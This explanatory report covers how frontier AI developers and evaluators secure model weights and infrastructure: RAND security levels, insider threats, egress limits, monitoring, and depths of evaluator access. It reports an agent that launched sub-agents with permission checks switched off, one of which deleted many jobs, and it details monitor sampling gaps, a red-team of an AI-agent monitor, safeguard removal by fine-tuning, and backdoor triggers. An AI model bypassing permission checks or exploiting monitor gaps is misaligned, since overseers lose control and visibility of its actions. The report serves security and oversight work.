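# Security norms for researcher access to frontier model weights and evaluation infrastructure

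## What is being protected, and from whom?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. Company staff build and test them. Outside the companies, independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research check developers' safety claims, government bodies run their own tests, and academics study how the models work inside. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

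All of these people need some access to a model or to the machines around it, and any access can become a route for theft, misuse or leakage to a rival state. Developers and governments therefore limit who can access what, from where and for how long. These limits come from company policy, contracts, export-control law and the conditions that universities and funders attach to research. They cover details such as which laptop a researcher may take abroad and which colleague may see a test result.

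### Four assets and what a thief gains

Most of the attention goes to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, explains that weights are attractive to thieves because they combine the data, algorithms and computing power that went into training. Estimates at the time put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, while about 750 words of output from a finished model cost less than half a cent. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, but the report suggests an attacker might infer it from the weights.

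Evaluation results record what a model did under test. Evaluators often test for dangerous abilities before the developer has added safeguards, so the results show what the model could do for someone who removes them. Notes on which tricks defeated a safeguard are even more useful to an attacker, who can follow them as instructions. A rival developer would read the same files to see how far ahead or behind it is.

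Evaluation infrastructure covers the test questions, software, isolated computers, credentials and stored results that evaluators use to measure a model. A developer who obtained the questions could train a model to pass, which would make the test results meaningless. Stolen credentials can give attackers access to further data and systems. Hurel and colleagues describe a case from August 2025 in which attackers stole login tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts. The attackers used the tokens to extract large volumes of customer data and search for more passwords and keys. The case did not involve AI evaluation, but an evaluator's account on a developer's platform similarly gives a trusted outsider access that an attacker could steal.

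Computing power is the fourth asset. Stolen weights are useless without suitable chips to run them, and using a stolen training method takes far more chips. An intruder on a computing cluster might run or train models at the owner's expense, or look for weights in the machines' memory. Knowledge of how a cluster works is also valuable. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing details of the hardware and software behind the company's AI training centres. Hurel and colleagues found too little public detail to tell whether anyone had replicated a model as a result.

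### Why a leak is permanent

A company can't cancel stolen model weights the way it can cancel a stolen password, because the weights are numbers in a file on someone else's disk. Retraining its own model leaves the stolen copy working. In February 2023 Meta sent its new language model, LLaMA, to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server to switch off. In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

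When a company offers a model as an online service, it screens prompts, blocks some answers, logs what users ask and closes accounts, all on its own servers. Someone with a private copy of the model can run it without any of these safeguards. Refusals that the developer trained into the model are part of the copy, but the new holder can remove them by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples. A common illustration is WormGPT, a 2023 chatbot for criminals, whose creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J, a small model with openly published weights, on data about malware. GPT-J had little safety training to remove, so the case is better evidence that a holder can specialise a model for crime than that stripping safeguards is easy.

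None of this applies to models whose developers publish the weights. RAND left these models out of its analysis, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

### Three depths of access

Both what a researcher can learn and much of what they could steal depend on how far into the model they can see. Hurel and colleagues use three levels of access from a scheme by Jacob Charnock and co-authors.

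Black-box access lets a researcher query the model and read its answers. A common task at this level is to send the model several hundred harmful requests in different wordings and count how often it refuses.

With grey-box access, the researcher can see or change some of the model's internals. The developer might reveal the probability the model assigned to each word it produced, or let the researcher fine-tune it on their own dataset. A typical task is to fine-tune a model on a few thousand harmless examples and then check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

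White-box access gives a researcher full access to a model, including its weights. The researcher might record the model's internal activity while it gives true and false answers, look for a pattern that separates the two, and then alter that pattern to see whether the answers change. This work can take place on the developer's machines, so white-box access doesn't require giving the researcher a copy of the weights.

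Deeper access carries more risk, but even black-box access carries some. A user can collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them to copy some of the original's abilities, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models through the ordinary paid interface.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker could reach model weights, sorted into nine groups. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access-control system and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI (such as distillation), eavesdropping and other unusual ways into data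 or networks, physical entry, tampering with suppliers, and manipulating people. Some of these attacks are cheap. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

The paper then defines five classes of attacker by the size of the operation each could mount. The experts scored how feasible each route was for each class, from 1 to 5. A defence belongs to the lowest security level whose attacker could plausibly use the route it blocks, and each level includes all the defences of the levels below it.

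| Level | Attacker it is meant to withstand | Upper size of the operation | Some defences that enter here |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept on servers only, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with real access | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme |
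| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND says only that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" all or most of the attackers its level is meant to stop, and that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

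For researcher access, the step from SL2 to SL3 matters most, because SL2 does not address insiders at all, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. An insider is a person with authorised access, such as a member of the company's own research team, who could misuse that access, be coerced or make a damaging mistake.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on fundamentals about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, and others called such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The feasibility scores are rounded summaries of opinion, and RAND describes its benchmarks as informational,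 not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. A claim to have reached "SL4" therefore means that a company has done roughly what a panel of experts thought that level required.

### What has changed since 2024

RAND limited its 2024 report to the theft of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme to the techniques and know-how behind the models. It keeps the five attacker classes, renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 (for weights), adds a parallel set, ISL1 to ISL5 (for insights), and lists 44 attack routes. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so a defender has a chance of noticing the transfer, whereas an insight may fit into one conversation. Stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has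 the chips and engineers to use it. Protecting know-how places more restrictions on researchers themselves than protecting weights does, and at the top levels these include limits on their travel and communication.

Another group, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), has tried to turn SL5 into something a company could build. The first draft of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in March 2026, aims for readiness by 2028 or 2029. They widen the list of assets to include research software and the inputs and outputs of the most sensitive models, and they want protection against sabotage as well as theft. They also count misaligned AI models, which might try to copy themselves out or spoil research, as a distinct kind of insider, though the draft contains no measures specific to them. They sort staff into five sensitivity levels, with deeper vetting at each. They leave open whether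 a private employer can vet people well enough to stop a determined state. The Institute for Security and Technology acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its page on the project behind the draft, that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5.

RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic about one narrow case, running finished models behind one-way data links. It argues that engineers could build such a system today with proven technology. The design requires fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, so it would allow little experimental research.

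The attacker classes may also become outdated. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will strengthen attackers with few resources. RAND defined its classes by headcount, time and money, so if a $10,000 operation can soon do what used to take $1 million, a company with every SL2 control in place could become vulnerable to the attackers SL2 was meant to stop.

### Theft, error and coercion

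Deliberate theft by a spy, criminal group, competitor or resentful employee is the easiest case to picture. Vetting, monitoring and the threat of prosecution all work by deterring such thieves or reducing their chances of success.

Deterrence does little to prevent honest mistakes, because nobody intends them. Hurel and colleagues describe a contractor for Anthropic that left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open to anyone on the web, with no sign of misuse. They classify the LLaMA leak as accidental exposure. That fits Meta's part in the leak, but somebody still had to upload the file. Many leaks probably combine carelessness by one party with a deliberate act by another. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigured systems, because such attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's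 skill. The experts worried most about people, including staff who let something slip at a conference or a party.

Coercion is different again, because the employee may be loyal and careful. A background check would find nothing, since the pressure can begin years after hiring. RAND lists extortion and bribery as separate routes to the weights. It helps to ensure that no single person can hand over the asset. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models. Such a rule also gives the employee some protection, since threatening one person is no longer enough.

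### Least privilege, need-to-know and time limits

Nearly all the rules on researcher access draw on three old security principles. Least privilege means each person gets only the access their task requires. Need-to-know applies the same idea to information, so seniority or curiosity is not a reason to see a file. Time-limited access ends on a set date unless someone renews it.

Suppose an outside evaluator has three weeks to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks. Under least privilege, she gets an account that can query that model and nothing else on the network. Under need-to-know, she cannot see the results of the biological-weapons tests. Her account expires automatically on the last day because forgotten accounts are a standing weakness, which Hurel and colleagues treat as a separate risk category called "access persistence".

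RAND places least privilege at SL1, its lowest security level, so it is basic practice for any organisation. It is still awkward for research. In the second week of a three-week evaluation, an evaluator may notice something odd that only the model's internals could explain. She then has to stop and ask for more access, and the answer may come after the three weeks are up.

### Who makes the rules, and which ones bind

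Companies write most of the rules that researchers deal with day to day. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces one such set of rules, an earlier version of Anthropic's security standard. The standard covered threats from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, internal employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state attacks tailored to the company, so it is closest to RAND's SL3. Employment contracts bind staff to such a policy, but for the company it is mostly a public promise that the company can rewrite.

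Evaluators have their own handling rules and also sign the developer's terms, which a court can enforce as a contract. University policies bind staff and students through employment and enrolment. Funders' grant conditions bind only the researchers who accept their grants.

Only governments can bind everyone in their jurisdiction, but not all of their measures are compulsory. Export-control law binds both companies and universities, and in the United States it can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export. The EU's AI Act requires providers to evaluate any of their general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk, and to protect those models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The testing agreements between US developers and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation are voluntary, as is signing the EU's Code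 of Practice. The code details how providers can meet the Act's duties and commits signatories to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". It does not define how much access is sufficient, so the developer and the evaluator have to negotiate it.

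## How do AI companies limit what their own researchers can reach?

A company that trains a frontier model has to give some of its own staff access to the weights so they can train, run and repair the model. It uses controls to limit who has access and what they can do with it. Anthropic has published some detail about its controls in its February 2026 Risk Report, which names ten that protect the weights of its more dangerous models.

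By Anthropic's own account, all ten controls are in place. METR (2026) externally reviewed the February report's section on automated research but not its section on weight security. When Anthropic repeated the list in August, it redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Readers therefore can't tell whether the caveats are trivial. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, to request outside reviews of these reports. The trust had not requested one for the August report, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

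### Sorting models and approving access

Anthropic applies a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to models that could give real help with the threats it prioritizes, such as biological weapons, and a baseline called ASL-2 to the rest. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 required ASL-3, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

Internal models are harder to sort. Companies keep some versions that never refuse a request, for use in tests, and others that researchers have trained to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on protecting such models, warns that a small internal variant may never go through a dangerous-capability test, in which case nothing triggers stronger security. The essay proposes that companies list all their internal models and screen each one automatically. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework,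 its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires extra safeguards during development, but only for models that have reached, or that OpenAI expects to reach, its "Critical" threshold.

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights of models in its protected tier. In an earlier policy statement, the company said it was implementing two-party controls, and in May 2025 it listed two-party authorisation among its ASL-3 security measures.

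Approval by a colleague has limits. A busy approver may accept requests without checking them, and approval doesn't control what the researcher does afterwards. It also protects the weights but doesn't restrict use of the model. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software query a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody took any weights.

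### Approved devices, software and networks

Several of the ten controls work together to limit what an attacker can do with a stolen login. Suppose an attacker copies a researcher's login token, the small file that keeps her signed in. Anthropic makes privileged cloud accounts sign in again every hour, so the token works for an hour at most. Even then, the attacker can't use it for sensitive operations from their own computer, because Anthropic's systems reject those operations from outside approved network locations. To sign in again, the attacker would need the researcher's physical security key and a laptop that the company manages.

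The attacker's remaining option is to work through the researcher's own laptop. Anthropic uses binary allowlisting there, which blocks any program that isn't on a pre-approved list, however it got onto the laptop. This stops most malware, but it can't stop someone from misusing an approved program. If researchers need the programming language Python, the list has to include it, and Python will run almost any script an attacker writes.

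Anthropic also separates its networks by sensitivity, so an intruder in the office email system can't move straight to the training cluster. Cloud storage rules block anyone from writing weights to locations the company doesn't control.

Cutting a network off from the outside completely is a much bigger step, and Anthropic has only partly taken it. In October 2026, Anthropic said in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, but without physical security to match. The company plans to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments "in the near future" and has begun putting other controls from the prototype into production.

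### What an egress limit stops

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. At 100 megabits a second, an intruder could copy it out in about 22 hours, over a weekend when staff are away. At 1 megabit a second, the same transfer would take about 93 days, giving the security team much longer to detect it.

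The same limits do less against smaller files:

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| The same weights, compressed to half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| A distilled model of 100 billion weights, half a byte each | 50 gigabytes | 67 minutes | 4.6 days |
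| Notes and code for a training method | 1 megabyte | Under a tenth of a second | 8 seconds |

Compression somewhat reduces the model's quality, and a distilled copy has only some of the original's abilities, but a thief may accept either. The limit makes no practical difference to the theft of a training method.

A patient thief can also stay well below the cap to avoid setting off an alarm. At a tenth of the 1-megabit limit, the full file would take two and a half years, by which time the model would be out of date. At a tenth of the 100-megabit limit, it would take nine days. Slow theft is therefore a serious problem mainly where the cap is high. The cap also has to apply to the combined traffic leaving the protected area, because ten machines each sending 1 megabit a second would move the full file in about nine days.

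Machines that serve customers can't have a very low cap on outbound data. A service that produces a million tokens (word fragments) a second, at about four bytes each, needs 32 megabits a second for its text alone. At that rate, someone who could disguise weights as that text would get a terabyte of them out in under three days. A research cluster that serves no customers can have a much lower cap.

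Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its network but does not publish the rate. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that Anthropic enforces this limit in the network, whereas RAND's SL4 asks for a limit in hardware. An intruder who takes over the network's management software could raise the network limit, but a hardware limit is much harder to change remotely. Neither limit stops someone from carrying the weights out on a memory card.

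### Logs, and the AI agents that researchers use

Companies also keep logs to catch what the other controls miss. Anthropic says it gathers its security logs in one place and uses software to flag unusual patterns. Researchers now hand much of their work to AI agents that write code and run commands for them. An agent with a researcher's permissions can reach whatever the researcher can, so the logs increasingly have to cover agents as well as people.

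In February 2026 Anthropic described an AI monitor that checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands made by the company's coding agent for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 alerts a week. A second AI model discarded the common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In a pilot test, the monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks. That figure doesn't account for the second model's filtering, so it doesn't show how many attacks would reach the researcher.

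By August, monitoring coverage varied widely, according to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. One monitor covered all the extended reasoning from common types of agent. Another sampled 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. If the sampling is random, the monitor would have about a 10% chance of checking at least one of 50 harmful actions in that last category. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This outside test covered the monitoring of AI agents, not the protection of weights.

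The August report also described a failure involving an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

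Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Its larger goal, so far only a promise, is to have central records of all critical AI development work by January 2027, with AI models searching them for signs of misconduct by people or other models.

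### Compartments and staff screening

Compartmentalization applies the need-to-know rule to whole projects, so a researcher on one can't read another's code or results. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted a version called "tenting". While OpenAI was developing o1, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI kept some technology on offline computers, required fingerprint scans at certain doors and blocked outside network connections unless someone had approved them. This is a press account of internal practices, any of which OpenAI could drop without announcing it.

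Compartments matter most for know-how, which can be as short as a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in the conference talk *Security*. The defence is to have fewer people know such secrets and to choose those people carefully.

Staff screening is central to the draft SL5 standard, though it is not among Anthropic's ten controls. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that Thiergart co-leads. The group aims to give US companies the option of SL5 security, and its draft is not binding. Under the draft's five sensitivity levels, an engineer who can alter the training of the most sensitive model would undergo much deeper vetting than one who maintains the company website.

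Thiergart's talk helps explain why the draft doesn't simply borrow the government's system. She argued that US security clearances take too long for companies hiring this quickly, and that many of the technical staff are not US citizens and would be impossible to replace. She also thought the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much. The Task Force therefore needs a private form of vetting that is quicker than a clearance and works without the intelligence files a government can access.

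Vetting also tends to leave out the people at the top. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt controls strong enough to bind every employee, including the chief executive, once models can do the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations on its own. Its separate company plans for that stage include central records but no limits on the chief executive.

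### What other companies and the EU code promise

The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its security recommendations on RAND's levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These levels are targets, and the framework does not show which controls are already working.

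Meta's February 2025 framework focuses on who gets access. Meta says it will restrict access to a core research team if a model reaches its "high" risk threshold, and to a small number of experts if it reaches the "critical" threshold. Meta also promises to protect critical models against theft where this is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves the company to decide how much security it can afford.

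The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Signatories have to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and the answer must include insiders and outside attackers who are not states. The code then lists measures for unreleased weights:

- a register of every device and location that holds them
- encryption of stored copies
- multifactor login, and access only for the people and software that need it
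- background checks on staff and contractors who could read or change them
- independent security reviews

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The signatories have therefore committed in writing to background checks and outside reviews, a commitment that Anthropic's own list of ten controls does not include. They may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

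### The Linwei Ding case

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for its AI data centres. The job gave him authorised access to confidential details of the chips, the machines and the software that makes them work together. According to the March 2024 indictment, he began copying this material in May 2022. He pasted text from Google's files into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Over about a year he took more than 500 files. The charges concerned Google's trade secrets, not government secrets, although Thiergart described the files in her talk as documents on classified chip design.

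Google first noticed in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned later that month. Google then learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own AI company. Google cut off his access and searched his network history, which revealed the earlier uploads. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at an office entrance on days when Ding was in China.

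Prosecutors added economic espionage charges in February 2025. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Each espionage count carries a maximum prison term of 15 years, and each theft count carries a maximum of ten.

Most of the controls in Anthropic's list would have done little to stop Ding. He used his own account and an ordinary app on a company laptop, and his files were far too small to trigger an egress limit. Google's logs contained the evidence, but nobody searched them until there was another reason to suspect him. Preventing uploads to personal accounts would have blocked the method he used, and narrower compartments might have reduced what he could read.

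### How secure are the companies now?

In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might be starting on SL4 measures and some were still much lower. She presented this as her own estimate, since nobody publishes such ratings. She also said that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' laptops. RAND's SL2 requires companies to keep weights on servers, so any company with weights on laptops had not finished SL2.

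*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a year later, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. Security may have improved during that year, or the two observers may have judged differently, since neither scored a company against RAND's full list. The essay does credit Anthropic with some SL4 measures, including its approved-software list.

Anthropic's own description of its security casts doubt on whether it meets even SL3, which is supposed to withstand an employee with real access. Its ASL-3 protections are not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", state programmes that target the company, or about ten non-state groups with resources comparable to a state's. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently withstand such insiders and states.

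The scope of this exclusion depends on who counts as a sophisticated insider. Anthropic defines the term as anyone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights". A critic argued in a public exchange that, read literally, this includes many people outside Anthropic. Its models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where managers can reach the machines. If those managers count as insiders, Anthropic's standard doesn't promise protection against people who work for its competitors, which few readers of the policy would expect. If they don't count, Anthropic has promised strong protection against them, which the critic believed it was failing to provide.

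A member of Anthropic's staff replied that he had understood the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He had asked colleagues why the policy was worded differently but still wasn't sure. On his reading, the standard does cover attacks by data-centre workers who have physical access but no authorisation. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but said that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

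The rest of the argument was about hardware. A defender of the cloud companies cited Amazon's Nitro system, which gives Amazon's staff no way into customers' data, and a review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps in that design. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access to a machine have a long record of breaking into it. Both can be right, since a system can lock out every ordinary administrator and still be broken into by a skilled team that has the machine itself.

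The exchange did not settle whether Anthropic met its standard, because the relevant evidence is private. It showed that the company's staff and its readers understood a central term differently, and the February 2026 report still has the disputed wording. Outsiders also have less to check now, because Anthropic found the lists of required controls in earlier versions of its policy too rigid and dropped them.

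Known security lapses are another kind of evidence. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system and several incidents at Anthropic in spring 2026, including the accidental publication of the source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. None of these involved the theft of weights, so they are weak evidence of how well the weights are protected. But they show that both companies had trouble with routine security, and an attacker would look for such mistakes first.

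Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the U.S. government should treat these companies' security as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to private business decisions. Anthropic's policy partly supports this view. The company recommends security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts, but as a goal for the whole industry, because it fears that a developer that stopped to build such protection alone would fall behind less careful rivals.

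### What strict controls cost researchers

Much AI research consists of running an experiment, looking at the result, changing one setting and running it again. If each run takes 30 minutes, a researcher can do more than a dozen in a working day, but only three if each change also needs a two-hour approval. A company can avoid some of this delay by approving a series of experiments at once, though the approver then knows less about what each one will do.

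Egress limits are especially awkward for people who study how models work inside. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token it reads. A recording of its activity over 1,000 tokens comes to 2 gigabytes, which would take about four and a half hours to transfer out at 1 megabit a second. Researchers can analyse the recording inside the protected system and take out only a chart, but then all their software has to be inside too. Research software often depends on dozens of small packages written by volunteers, and the security team would have to check or replace each one.

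A less visible drawback of compartments is that researchers have fewer colleagues with whom they can discuss a problem, and may never hear of a result from another team that would have saved them a month of work. Safety research may suffer more than other work, because much of it involves testing the newest and most capable models, which companies guard most closely.

All of this is reasoning from how researchers work. Measurements are scarce, though Anthropic has begun to collect some. In May 2026 it postponed its work on extreme security to move the same people to a long list of ordinary improvements, which it expected to do more good. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October, most of its effort on the prototype was going into running real workloads there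 to measure the loss of productivity. Its public update does not give the result.

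## How much access do outside evaluators need, and what does it put at risk?

Outside evaluators usually see far less of a model than the developer's own staff do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. A small number could query a model before its release, often for only a few days. Hardly any had seen training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how the developer trained the model.

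How much access evaluators need depends on what they want to know. They can check whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent just by asking it. But to find out what a thief could get out of a stolen copy of the model, they need to be able to do what the thief would do, including retraining it.

### What evaluators can learn by asking

With black-box access, an evaluator can run sets of test questions, write attacks by hand, or use software to search for prompts that get past the safeguards. The evaluator can also develop an attack on a model with public weights and then try it on the closed one. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) notes that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

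Critics of query-only access mainly object that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. If somebody has tampered with a model's training so that it misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, the model will pass every test that leaves out the phrase. Querying also doesn't reveal whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter in front of it. A thief who copies the weights doesn't get the filter, so an evaluator who can't tell the two apart may badly underestimate the danger of theft.

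Developers can solve the filter problem without exposing any internals. They can let evaluators switch the filters off, query a version that never refuses, and read the reasoning the model writes out before its answer (its chain of thought). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts all of this as black-box access.

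Rare behaviour takes many queries to catch. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator has to send the prompt about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. Testing 1,000 such prompts takes about 3 million queries. Brundage and colleagues list very low limits on query rates among the obstacles that evaluators face.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit. Querying produces evidence about the actual system, works regardless of its design, and exposes less than deeper access does. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice. This claim is too strong, because Brundage and colleagues report that some providers swap in weaker or compressed versions when their servers are overloaded, without telling the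 evaluator.

The defence of black-box access and the paper by Casper and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither paper objects to querying, but the defence does not specify when an audit needs more access. Casper and colleagues argue that access should match the level of scrutiny people expect from the audit.

### What deeper access adds

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. If the developer reveals these probabilities, an evaluator can calculate the chance of a given answer without waiting for it to appear. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 has a chance of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. That figure covers only one exact wording, so the method works best for short answers, such as the letter the model picks in a multiple-choice test.

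The probabilities also reveal part of the model's design. In its last step, a typical model turns a list of perhaps 10,000 internal numbers into scores for 100,000 or more tokens. Every score is a weighted sum of the numbers in that list, so someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out how long the list is. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 research by Nicholas Carlini and co-authors on inferring a model's size and architecture from such outputs.

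Fine-tuning lets an evaluator look for abilities that safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model sees roughly what someone who stole the weights would have after a little work, and also what a paying customer could do if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

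Gradients measure how much each small change to the input would push the model towards a chosen answer. With them, attack software can improve a prompt step by step instead of guessing. The result is often gibberish that no human tester would think to try. An evaluator can also alter the model's internal activity directly to see whether any nearby internal state produces harmful behaviour.

Reading a model's internal activity can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An evaluator who can only ask the model questions has to collect answers and judge whether they look like flattery. With access to internal activity, an evaluator can train a simple classifier to detect from it whether the user said they were liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model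 is less likely to be adapting its answers to that information. But the classifier may fail because it is too crude, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

| Kind of test | Least access it needs | What it can find | What the access puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and handwritten attacks | Queries | Obvious dangerous abilities, common ways past the safeguards | Answers that someone could use for distillation |
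| Tests with safeguards off | Queries to a less protected version | What the model can do if its safeguards fail | A model that will help with crimes |
| Measuring rare answers | Output probabilities | Behaviour too rare to catch by sampling | Clues to the model's size and design |
| Retraining tests | Fine-tuning | Abilities hidden by safety training | Data and methods for removing safeguards |
| Gradient attacks and study of internals | Gradients and activations | Failures that ordinary prompts miss, signs of deliberate underperformance | Possibly enough to reconstruct parts of the model |
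| Review of how the developer works | Documents, data, code, interviews | Skipped steps, selective reporting, bad training data | Trade secrets |

Most of the evidence for the deepest tests comes from models with public weights. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Similar benefits are reasonable to expect with closed models, but nobody has publicly measured them.

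Papers also use the names of the access levels differently. Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues say it requires white-box access or a remote equivalent. Brundage and colleagues count access to chain of thought as grey-box. An agreement to provide "grey-box access" is therefore ambiguous unless it also lists what the evaluator can do.

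### Documents, time and money

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Some problems are much easier to find in these materials than in the model. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Evaluators who know what the developer has already tested can also spend their time on other tests.

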